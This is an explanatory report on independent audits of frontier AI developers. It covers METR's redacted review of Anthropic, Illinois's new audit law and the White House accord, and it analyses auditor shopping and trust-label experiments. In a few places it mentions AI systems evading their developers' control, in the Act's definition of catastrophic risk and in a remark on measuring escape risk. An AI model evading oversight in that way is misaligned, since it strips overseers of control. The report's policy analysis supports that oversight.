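Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is hard to dispute. The second can also serve safety, because publishing a method for building more powerful models would help Anthropic's competitors, including any that take less care. But a company could use commercial sensitivity to justify withholding almost anything, since it has a commercial reason to hide embarrassing facts as well as valuable ones. Someone other than the company therefore needs to judge each redaction.

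Sharing secrets with auditors carries a security risk, because an auditor becomes a more attractive target as it learns more about frontier developers. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

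The case for publishing more is strongest where the evidence is ambiguous. When an auditor has only counted fire extinguishers, readers lose little by not seeing the photographs. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted in November had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have reached a different estimate from the same material. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues more broadly that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't inspect. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

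One compromise would be to show the full report to a few more people who can keep it confidential. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, wrote to Anthropic in November about the redactions in METR's assessment. White replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

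The refusal left METR as the only outside body known to have examined this evidence and published a conclusion about it. A parliamentary committee may not be the best place for technical secrets, but a second auditor, or a government institute that already handles classified material, could read the full version and say publicly whether it agreed. Ordinary readers still could not check the evidence, but they would no longer depend on a single organization that needs Anthropic's cooperation for its next report.

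Companies could also publish redacted passages later. Training details lose much of their commercial value once competitors have overtaken the model, which may take only a year or so. Information about weapons or security might have to stay secret for much longer. Promising to release the rest by a set date would give both the company and its auditor a reason to be careful, since other experts could eventually see what they had left out.

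## What must frontier developers have audited and make public?

METR could examine Anthropic's evidence only because Anthropic allowed it to. No US state will require a frontier developer to hire an outside auditor until January 2028, when the audit rules in a new Illinois law start to apply. California and New York require developers to publish safety documents but don't require an independent audit. The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but the accord doesn't commit them to releasing the auditors' findings.

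### Who needs an audit in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. It applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that trains one is a frontier developer, but it needs an audit only if it is "large", meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small lab with a rich parent company needs an audit, while an independent start-up could train an equally powerful model and not need one until its own revenue passed the threshold.

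The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its most demanding parts don't apply to large developers until 1 January 2028. From then, each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. Each large developer must also hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

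The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could presumably qualify by bringing in a few such specialists. The Act doesn't require the accreditation that some critics want. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and can replace it the following year, so the main conflict of interest from Gujarat's old system remains.

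The rules on access are stronger. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but an auditor with few notes would struggle to show a second auditor how it reached its conclusions.

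Audits must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI auditing is too new to have standards as well established as those of financial auditing, so the first auditors in Illinois will have to work out part of what the phrase means.

### What the report contains and who gets it

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The report should describe how the auditor worked, what kind of information it reviewed, who took part and any conflicts of interest they had. The lead auditor must sign it.

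This covers most of what a usable report needs, but the Act doesn't explicitly require auditors to state a level of assurance or identify which versions of a model they examined. A report could therefore comply and still leave readers unsure how much to rely on it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. The developer may write the summary itself, as HireVue did with its press release, but anyone can compare this summary with the redacted report. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report, so an audit that starts late in 2028 might not become public until 2029.

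State officials receive more information than the public does, though not always about the audit.

| Information | What state officials get | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Audit report | The redacted copy | The redacted copy and a summary |
| Auditor's notes and working papers | Nothing routinely | No right to see them, even if the state obtains them |
| Risks from the developer's internal use of its models | A summary of any assessment, normally every three months | No right to see these summaries |
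| Critical safety incidents | A report within 72 hours of the developer having good reason to believe one has happened | Anonymized, combined information once a year from 2029 |

Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as they can without revealing it.

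Officials who ask for the audit report are entitled only to the redacted version. But another part of the Act exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit. When officials don't have the unredacted report, the best check on redactions may be the next year's auditor, who can read the unredacted documents and has to assess whether the developer followed the rules for publishing them.

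### Does the audit reach the model?

Under the Act, auditors check whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, and they assess the developer's internal controls. They don't have to decide whether a model is safe or how often it fails. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a guide to the Act by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which is broader than what the Act requires.

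The developer also writes much of the standard it has to meet. It must explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the Act doesn't specify the thresholds. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model that gives novices modest help with a biological weapon, and another promises to delay only a model that could guide them through the whole process. Both could pass, although the second might release a much more dangerous model. The privacy assessments that measured Google against its own goals had the same weakness.

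A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. Publishing the framework gives some protection against this, because outsiders can criticise a weak one. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it can't quietly lower its standards after a bad test result.

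The Act does not cover most everyday failures. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon capable of mass harm, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The risk of a medical chatbot giving thousands of patients the wrong dose, one at a time, would not meet this definition. A hospital choosing between two chatbots could therefore learn little from both developers' audit reports about which gives better advice.

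The audit can still cover the model indirectly. The section that auditors check bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer publishes a test result showing that its model can't help with cyberattacks, an auditor could reasonably ask for the test records, and perhaps for access to the model to rerun a sample of the tests. METR found the miscounted survey in much the same way, by comparing Anthropic's public statement with its private evidence. But the Act gives auditors a right to "materials" without mentioning the model itself, so a reluctant developer could argue that documents are enough.

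The audit also doesn't strictly cover whether developers reported their safety incidents, because that duty is in a different section. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with "the Act's obligations", which seems broader than the Act's wording. An auditor who wanted to know how often the safeguards had failed would probably ask for the incident records anyway.

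### What happens to a developer that fails

A large developer that doesn't get an audit, doesn't publish a required document or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue to enforce the Act.

A bad audit report carries no penalty of its own, but it could show the attorney general that the developer had broken its framework. The maximum penalty for a first violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company that needs an audit, so most developers would probably worry more about the publicity or losing customers. The threat is much weaker than in Gujarat, where the regulator cut off factories' utilities.

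Federal rules could replace the Illinois audit. The Act lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state designates it as equivalent. Those federal rules must require independent audits about as strict as Illinois's. California and New York have similar provisions without this condition, according to Morrison Foerster. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed the Act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers. If Congress overrode those laws before 2028, the first audit might never take place.

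### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were the models for much of the Illinois law. Both use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, though New York also requires that the computing used to train a model cost more than $100 million. New York defines a catastrophe as harm to at least 100 people rather than 50. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, as Illinois does, while California gives them 15 days. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

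Both laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, but neither requires an independent audit. A reader in California can find out what a developer has promised, but mostly has to rely on the developer's own account of whether it is keeping that promise. If something goes badly wrong, the reader may later find out that the developer broke it.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in July 2025, comes closer to having the models examined. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most advanced models to have independent external evaluators test them for the most serious risks, in addition to testing by their own staff. A developer can skip the external testing if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed,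 or if it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception may matter a good deal while there are so few qualified evaluators.

Under the code, the detailed results go to the EU's AI Office. Signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. So although the EU gets outsiders to test the model, it guarantees the public little of what they find. Illinois will guarantee the public a report, but that report may involve no testing of the model.

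### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's description of four "layers" of control.

The companies agree to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team make sure this monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external auditors and makes sure the company fixes any problems. This would let internal auditors report directly to the board, as Schuett recommended.

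The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to these deadlines, according to Stan:

| | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| People who check safety | A safety team inside the company, and an outside auditor under contract | A compliance review by independent directors (an aim, not a firm promise) |
| Technical controls | A public plan with a schedule | Minimum standards within each company |

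The auditors may arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to apply, which is slightly awkward but does no harm if they spend January learning how the company works. A bigger problem is that each company seems free to set its own "minimum internal standards", so "operating as intended" could mean something different at each one.

The companies have to announce only their plan for technical controls. The auditors report to the board committee, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, mentions no duty to publish their findings or give them to the government. Under the accord, companies should develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Mark Zuckerberg also stressed the need for public confidence at the White House, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). But unless a company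 volunteers the report, customers will know only that it has hired an auditor, which gives them very little basis for calibrated trust.

A company that misses a date faces no definite consequence. Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding, and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, says it carries no penalties. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that when the task force instructed developers in October to report incidents, it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". That warning may influence companies that want to stay on good terms with the administration.

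A company could be in more trouble for lying about meeting a deadline than for missing it. From January 2027, Illinois can fine a large frontier developer for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A false claim to have hired a safety auditor might well count.

### Should publication be mandatory?

Illinois's legislators have decided that audit reports should be published, at least in redacted form. Cotra's argument that researchers need to see the evidence behind judgements about risk also supports wider publication, though she was not writing about this law. The White House generally opposes new rules for AI developers, though it has not specifically criticised the publication of audits. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the White House's preference for working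 with AI companies instead of regulating them.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that one signatory, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the companies as having accepted responsibility for safety. The accord itself says it may make sense to turn its commitments into law. Even then, Congress could require audits without requiring anyone to publish them.

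One good reason to require publication is that it opens the auditor's work to scrutiny as well as the developer's. If outside experts can read the methods and see who signed the report, a careless auditor risks its reputation with more people than the client's board. A legal duty to publish also stops companies from releasing only flattering results. METR's project with four developers let any of them withdraw without the public knowing, which may have been necessary to get them to take part. A developer that needs an audit under Illinois law won't be able to withdraw secretly.

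The usual objections to publishing a report, that it could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, are serious but justify removing passages rather than withholding the whole report. Anthropic raised both objections when defending its redactions, and Illinois already allows developers to remove such passages.

A more difficult objection is that publication could make audits less candid. A developer that expects the attorney general to read every criticism has a reason to dispute the wording and to give the auditor no more than the law requires. It may also prefer an unambitious framework, because a company that promises a lot and falls slightly short could look worse than one that promises little. Mandatory access for auditors helps with the first problem, but only minimum standards for every developer would properly deal with the second, and the Act doesn't set any.

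Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, so that they can find and fix problems early. The Act would not require them to publish the trial's results. If developers take this advice, they will fix some faults because they expect a later report to be public, and the public may never hear about those faults.

Under Illinois's current rules, officials may have to decide whether to investigate a developer based on a report from which the developer has removed the most relevant passages. The state could make the redactions more credible by giving a few officials the unredacted report, under the same security rules that apply to auditors. This would increase the risk of leaks, but the state already receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal models.

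## What can a reader infer from a published report, or from a missing one?

Illinois's law will give the public a redacted audit report on every large frontier developer. For anything the law doesn't cover, customers will mostly see what companies choose to release. In both cases, how much readers can infer from a report depends on facts it often omits, such as how often the auditor passes bad systems and whether anyone would have published a failed audit.

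### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 70% of AI systems are sound, meaning that they meet the audit's criteria. A strict auditor passes 95% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. The figures are hypothetical, but the reasoning works for any others. Out of 1,000 systems, the auditor passes 665 of the 700 sound ones and 90 of the 300 unsound ones, so the probability that a system with a pass is sound is

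665 / (665 + 90) ≈ 0.88.

A buyer who knew nothing else about the system should therefore raise their confidence in it from 70% to 88%. The same calculation produces quite different results for other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Sound systems with a pass | Unsound systems with a pass | Chance that a system with a pass is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strict auditor | 665 | 90 | 88% |
| One lax auditor, who passes 98% of sound systems and 90% of unsound ones | 686 | 270 | 72% |
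| The same lax auditor, when half the developers of sound systems don't apply | 343 | 270 | 56% |
| Three strict auditors, when the developer can publish any one pass | 700 | 197 | 78% |

The lax auditor fails fewer sound systems than the strict one, so even a developer with a sound system might prefer it. But its pass raises the buyer's confidence that a system is sound by only two percentage points, because it passes nearly every unsound system too.

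Real auditors can be this lax. Particulate readings from Gujarat's old audit system imply that its auditors passed at least 88% of the plants that were over the limit.

A pass can even be a bad sign. If careless developers all apply to a lax auditor and careful ones don't bother, a system that passed is less likely to be sound than one picked at random. Something similar seems to have happened with website privacy seals.

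Readers of an AI audit report rarely know how many unsound systems the auditor passes. The auditor's pass rate is a clue, but a high rate could also mean that its clients' systems are sound. Testing the auditor would be better. *Quality Disclosure and Certification: Theory and Practice* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of disclosure, mentions that many US motor vehicle departments anonymously test the inspectors who check cars' emissions. A regulator could do the same in AI by giving auditors a model with a known fault and seeing who finds it.

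How confident a buyer should be after a pass also depends on how many systems are sound to begin with. If 30% were sound, a pass from the strict auditor would raise the probability that a given system is sound to only 58%.

### Shopping for a favourable auditor

Suppose a developer with an unsound system has a 30% chance of getting a pass from one strict auditor. If it hires three auditors whose errors are independent, the chance that all three fail it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so it has a 66% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. This happens even if no auditor lowers its standards or acts dishonestly. The public learns less than it would have from one audit, although the developer has paid for three times as much auditing.

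Three audits would be very informative if the developer had to publish them all. Three passes would raise the probability that the system is sound to about 99%, while one pass and two failures would lower it to about 4%. If the developer publishes only one pass, a buyer can't tell these cases apart. A buyer who doesn't suspect the developer of shopping for a pass will put the probability at 88%.

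Banks did this with credit ratings. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes a former head of Moody's, who said that a bank unhappy with its rating could "tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor". In the paper's model, issuers see several ratings and publish only the best. This inflates the published ratings even if every agency is unbiased, but only for assets complex enough for agencies to disagree about. If the three auditors in the example always agreed, shopping would be pointless and the 88% figure for a pass would still hold.

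This result is worrying for AI because honest auditors could easily disagree. Skreta and Veldkamp also find that more competition between rating agencies makes the bias worse. AI needs more auditors, but each new one gives a developer another chance to pass. In their model, having investors commission the ratings reduces the bias but could also cause the market for information to collapse.

Auditors may also compete on leniency. Dranove and Jin describe how an emissions inspector can gain business from a reputation for easy passes. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) predicts a similar race to the bottom if AI developers choose their own auditors, and proposes that regulators choose them instead. Apollo is itself an auditor, so its proposal would limit its own clients' freedom to choose it.

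A less drastic remedy is to make developers disclose every auditor they approach. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* shows that if issuers can keep their contacts with rating agencies secret, investors don't know whether a missing rating was bad or never existed, and issuers can exploit that uncertainty. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would prevent shopping. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposed checklist for reporting AI evaluations, includes questions about how the auditors were selected and whether the developer had paid them before. The answers would be useful but wouldn't reveal whether another auditor had already failed the system.

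Developers preparing for Illinois's rules could shop for a lenient auditor without meaning to, because a private trial audit shows them how strict an auditor is before they choose one for the official audit.

### Why silence should count as bad news

A reader can draw a conclusion even when a developer publishes nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. Buyers can count the apples later, so the seller can't lie about the number but can leave the box unlabelled. A sensible buyer will assume an unlabelled box is empty, since a seller with even three apples could have said so. If the seller promises "at least six", the buyer will assume there are exactly six. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. By the same logic, customers should assume that a developer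 who reports blocking "at least 90%" of attacks blocked 90%.

Suppose the quality of AI systems is spread evenly from 0 to 100, audits measure it accurately, and customers pay according to the quality they expect. If nobody publishes, customers expect a score of 50, so every developer above 50 gains by publishing. The developers who stay silent now average 25, so those above 25 publish too. The average among those still silent falls to 12.5, and the process repeats until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this "unravelling".

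If unravelling worked perfectly, developers would publish without a law requiring it. Even a monopolist would have to reveal everything, which Grossman found remarkable. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman whose customer responds to missing information with "extreme skepticism".

Milgrom also considers a customer who has time to hear only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the customer should assume that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, if a developer ran 20 safety tests and published five, readers should assume that it did no better on the other 15 than on the weakest of the five. Readers can infer this only if they know that the developer ran 20 tests.

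### Why developers stay silent anyway

Unravelling stops early if publishing is expensive. Suppose it costs a developer the equivalent of 10 points of quality. If everyone below some threshold *t* stays silent, the silent systems average *t*/2. A developer exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so

*t* − 10 = *t*/2,

which gives *t* = 20. Developers below 20 stay silent, and customers treat them all as 10s. The threshold is always twice the cost in this example, so if publishing cost 50 points, nobody would do it.

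An audit can harm a developer beyond the fee it pays the auditor. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that a company that documents its system's weaknesses helps regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it, while a company that says little avoids this. They add that a risk the company recorded but didn't fix may do it more damage than one it never acknowledged. They are arguing for independent certification, but their point about these harms is plausible whether or not one accepts that remedy. It also implies that publishing a report may harm a developer more if the auditor was thorough.

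A certifier can get more developers to publish by grading less precisely. Suppose it gives every system between 15 and 25 the same grade. Customers value each of these systems at 20, which leaves its developer with 10 after the cost of publishing. Staying silent is worse, because the silent systems now average only 7.5. Developers of systems between 15 and 20 therefore publish too, and customers learn more overall despite the vaguer grade. *Coarse Grades* makes the general argument. But developers may prefer vague grades for their own reasons. According to *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018), simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and raising the standard for a pass could make the market work better.

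Unravelling also fails if readers aren't suspicious enough. If they treat every silent developer as average, a developer scoring below 50 does better by saying nothing. The silent systems average 25, but readers keep assuming 50, so the silent developers have no reason to publish. If only half of readers make this mistake, and developers care about the average impression they make, those scoring below about 33 stay silent.

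People do seem to read too little into missing information. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many recipients weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and the people withholding information predicted this fairly accurately. Consumers likewise tend to rate unlabelled AI products as middling.

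Even a suspicious reader may not know why a developer has published no audit report. Suppose half of all developers never commission an audit, for reasons unrelated to quality, and the rest hire the same strict auditor and publish only passes. A developer that publishes nothing may have failed an audit or never had one, so readers would put the chance that its system is sound at 59%. If they knew it had failed, they would put the chance at 14%. Hiding failures doesn't make a published pass less informative when there is only one auditor, but it prevents readers from telling failed systems from untested ones. METR's project with four frontier developers had this problem because companies could withdraw in secret.

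Some companies stay silent even when disclosure costs little and is easy to verify. Dranove and Jin cite a study of salad dressings, which found that many producers of higher-fat dressings didn't state the fat content until a US law forced them to. The fattiest dressings then lost a significant share of their sales. Some of the most successful AI companies disclose nothing about the size or design of their models, so customers evidently don't assume the worst, though size isn't the same as quality and customers may not care about it.

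### Audit-washing

A misleading report can do more harm than a missing one. In their German Marshall Fund paper, Goodman and Trehu use "audit-washing" to mean an inadequate audit that gives false assurance that a company follows norms or laws. In the earlier example, a reader who mistakes the lax auditor for the strict one believes that a system is 88% likely to be sound when the true figure is 72%. A hospital that required 80% would buy the system because of this mistake. Without the audit, it would have put the figure at 70% and looked elsewhere.

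A true statement about an audit can still mislead people. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies of New York City's law on hiring software, which found that an audit could meet the legal requirements without fully assessing bias. An employer could truthfully announce that its software had passed the audit required by law, and most applicants would assume the audit had assessed bias more thoroughly than it had.

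Goodman and Trehu also suggest that auditing a tool could make it look legitimate when perhaps it shouldn't exist. An auditor who checks whether a hiring game treats men and women equally seems to accept that the game measures something useful. Apollo Research worries that developers might do less safety work of their own because they expect auditors to catch problems, or might use the auditors as a legal shield after an accident.

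Defenders of publication reply that even a weak audit, once published, creates a record that others can check. For example, Alex Engler read HireVue's audit report and could show that the company's press release claimed too much. Chris Hoofnagle could compare Google's perfect privacy assessment with the court rulings against the company. Apollo adds that an audit can be worthwhile without catching every flaw, because finding some reduces the risk.

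The reply is convincing for reports that contain specific claims. If an auditor names the version of a chatbot and describes the questions, a researcher can repeat the test and may get a different answer. A claim like "the chatbot is safe" is too vague to test this way. Someone also needs the time and access to check, and the correction will probably reach fewer people than the original announcement. A weak audit with a detailed public report is therefore much better than one that produces only a certification label, but it can still be worse than no audit for customers who act on it before anyone checks it.

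### Does publication make people less frank?

Publication can also affect what auditors find and write down. An engineer who suspects that a filter won't stop a determined attacker might say so in an internal memo but hesitate if an auditor could quote the memo in a public report. Goodman and Trehu warn that people facing an audit may be reluctant to look for problems or to share them internally. They call this chilling effect difficult to quantify and don't try to measure it.

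The developer may also stop looking for problems. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to disclose everything it found. This undermines the disclosure argument too, since readers can't treat silence as an admission if the company doesn't know. A law can prevent this by requiring companies to run the tests as well as publish the results. Illinois's law doesn't specify which tests of the model the developer or the auditor must run.

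Auditors have their own reasons to limit what they report. METR, for example, left some unflattering claims out of its public report on the four developers. Goodman and Trehu add that auditors who fear being sued and have no clear standards may become too cautious to be useful. Publication could also make auditors more careful, since outside experts can check their work. There is too little evidence to say which effect is larger.

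But suppose publication makes audits less candid, so that the strict auditor passes 50% of unsound systems instead of 30%. A pass would still raise the probability of soundness to 82%, so readers would be better off than with a private audit, which would leave them at 70%. But the auditor would catch only 150 of the 300 unsound systems, compared with 210 in private, and developers can't fix faults they don't know about. If they would have fixed 60% of the systems that failed in private, they would have to fix 84% of those that failed in public to fix the same number. Whether publication makes AI more reliable could therefore depend on how much harder developers work on faults that outsiders can read about.

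Writing a full report for the board and a shorter one for the public would avoid some of this trade-off. Staff and auditors could be franker in the full version, though a court might still order the company to hand it over. But the public version could become too flattering, as Anthropic's did in describing how much AI had sped up the company's research. The auditor should at least state the same conclusion and level of assurance in both.

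Goodman and Trehu mention a proposal to protect companies from legal liability for what their internal audits find. Full protection would remove one reason to avoid looking for faults, but a company could then learn about a serious danger and not fix it. It might be better to protect only the findings that the company fixes by a set date.

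## Do people trust an AI system more when they learn it has been audited?

An audit report can lead customers to choose better AI only if it changes what they believe. Researchers have mostly tested this with certification labels, because few people would read a full report. Labels raised trust considerably in some experiments and had no measurable effect in others.

The most direct test, a 2026 survey experiment with 3,002 people, asked about audits themselves. It gave some participants extra information and used a conjoint design, in which people judge descriptions whose features vary at random so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Participants favored companies that had audits, but valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear whether they valued self-audits nearly as much as external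 audits or hardly at all.

### Labels that raised trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 302 people in Switzerland, chosen to match the population by age and gender. Each participant picked two imaginary uses of AI, one with high stakes (such as medical diagnosis or hiring) and one with low stakes (such as recommending music), and rated how much they would trust each system from 0 to 100. They then read about the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark that companies earn by passing an audit against 35 criteria, and rated both systems again as if each had the label.

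With the label, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. People also became more willing to use them, by about 8 points for the high-stakes systems and 5 for the low-stakes ones. These increases were modest, and people still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one.

The survey had no control group, which may have inflated the results. Participants answered the same questions twice. In between, the researchers explained the label and asked whether it would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so participants could easily guess how their ratings were expected to change.

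In *Beyond Black Boxes*, De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing a label to only some participants. In their smallest experiment, 128 people, most of them living in Germany, imagined applying to a company that used an AI called MyJob to screen job applicants. Those who saw a "trustworthy AI" label rated MyJob's competence 0.95 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more willing to use it.

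The label also raised agreement, by 0.84 points on average, with statements about MyJob's goodwill and integrity, including "MyJob cares about my well-being." An audit of recruitment software would not normally establish whether such statements are true. People seem to have treated the label as a general endorsement, much as the public tends to think a clean financial audit rules out fraud.

A follow-up with 232 people compared two versions of the label. The simple one raised ratings of MyJob's competence by 2.06 points. The longer one, which also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI that MyJob had supposedly met, raised them by 2.63. The longer label gave no test results, so people trusted MyJob more without getting any more evidence about how well it worked.

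The largest experiment, with 846 people, is the most convincing because its sample roughly matched the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. Some participants judged high-stakes AI systems, used for hiring and university admissions, and others judged low-stakes systems that recommend music and television series. The label raised competence ratings from 4.27 to 5.06. The label had about the same effect at high and low stakes, whereas Scharowski and colleagues had found a bigger effect at high stakes.

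Even this result may be too large to apply to an ordinary product. De Almeida and colleagues told the comparison group that the system "has not received a certification label". Companies don't usually say this about their products, and it could have lowered the group's ratings.

### What a label does to products without one

Each participant in the large experiment judged two systems. Some saw a label on one of the two, and the rest saw no labels. Seeing a labelled system lowered the unlabelled system's competence rating by 0.30 points, more than a third of what the label added to the labelled system's rating. It also made people less willing to use the unlabelled system.

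This could help the market if unlabelled systems really are worse, but it would also penalise a careful developer still waiting for one of the few qualified auditors. De Almeida and colleagues make a similar point about slow or biased certification.

The theory of unravelling depends on customers being suspicious when a company says nothing, and it is doubtful whether they are. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 people in Germany and Austria imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. Some had a traffic-light label (green for high trustworthiness, yellow for intermediate, red for low) and others had none. Green labels raised trust and red ones lowered it. The evidence that the grades affected trust is overwhelming, but Pfeuffer mainly reports the strength of that evidence, not how much each grade changed trust.

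People trusted the unlabelled products about as much as those with a yellow label, even though labelled and unlabelled products appeared in the same series, which should have made a missing label easy to notice. A company expecting a red grade would therefore do better to leave the label off, if that were legal.

The two experiments are compatible. De Almeida and colleagues stated that a system had no certificate, while Pfeuffer left the label out. If that explains the difference in results, a public register that listed uncertified products would make customers more suspicious of them than a voluntary label that companies can simply omit. Neither experiment tested this directly.

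Pfeuffer also found that people would pay more for a product with a better grade, which they must do if the market is to reward safer products. But the grades didn't affect how people rated the brand, so a red grade on one product might not hurt sales of the maker's other products. People had seen each brand with its label only once, though, and repeated bad grades might do more damage.

The participants read a description of seven criteria for trustworthy AI, but Pfeuffer deliberately set no thresholds for the green, yellow and red grades, and assigned the colours at random. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the label, but it also means people were willing to rely on a grade without knowing what a product had to do to earn it.

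### Seals that made no difference

In an online experiment, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024, *In seal we trust?*) found that seals on AI systems generally did not affect trust, but did increase it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This is consistent with the idea that people extend their trust in the issuer to the product, but it isn't conclusive, because people who trust certifiers may differ from other people in many ways.

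The best evidence against labels comes from *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025). The study asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to let an online adviser invest. Most got an AI adviser called FinBot, and the rest got a human.

The researchers described FinBot in three ways. Some people read nothing about its quality, some read that TÜV, a German testing organisation best known for inspecting cars, had certified it, and others read that experts had formally verified it, meaning that they had proved mathematically that it would take a client's preferences into account. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a test because it covers every possible input, not just the ones an auditor tried. But it covers only the property proved, so FinBot could respect a client's wish for low risk every time and still pick poor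 investments.

Neither assurance raised trust. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the plain FinBot at 3.16, the certified one at 3.06 and the verified one at 3.04, differences small enough to be due to chance. The sample was large enough that an effect like the one de Almeida and colleagues found would almost certainly have shown up.

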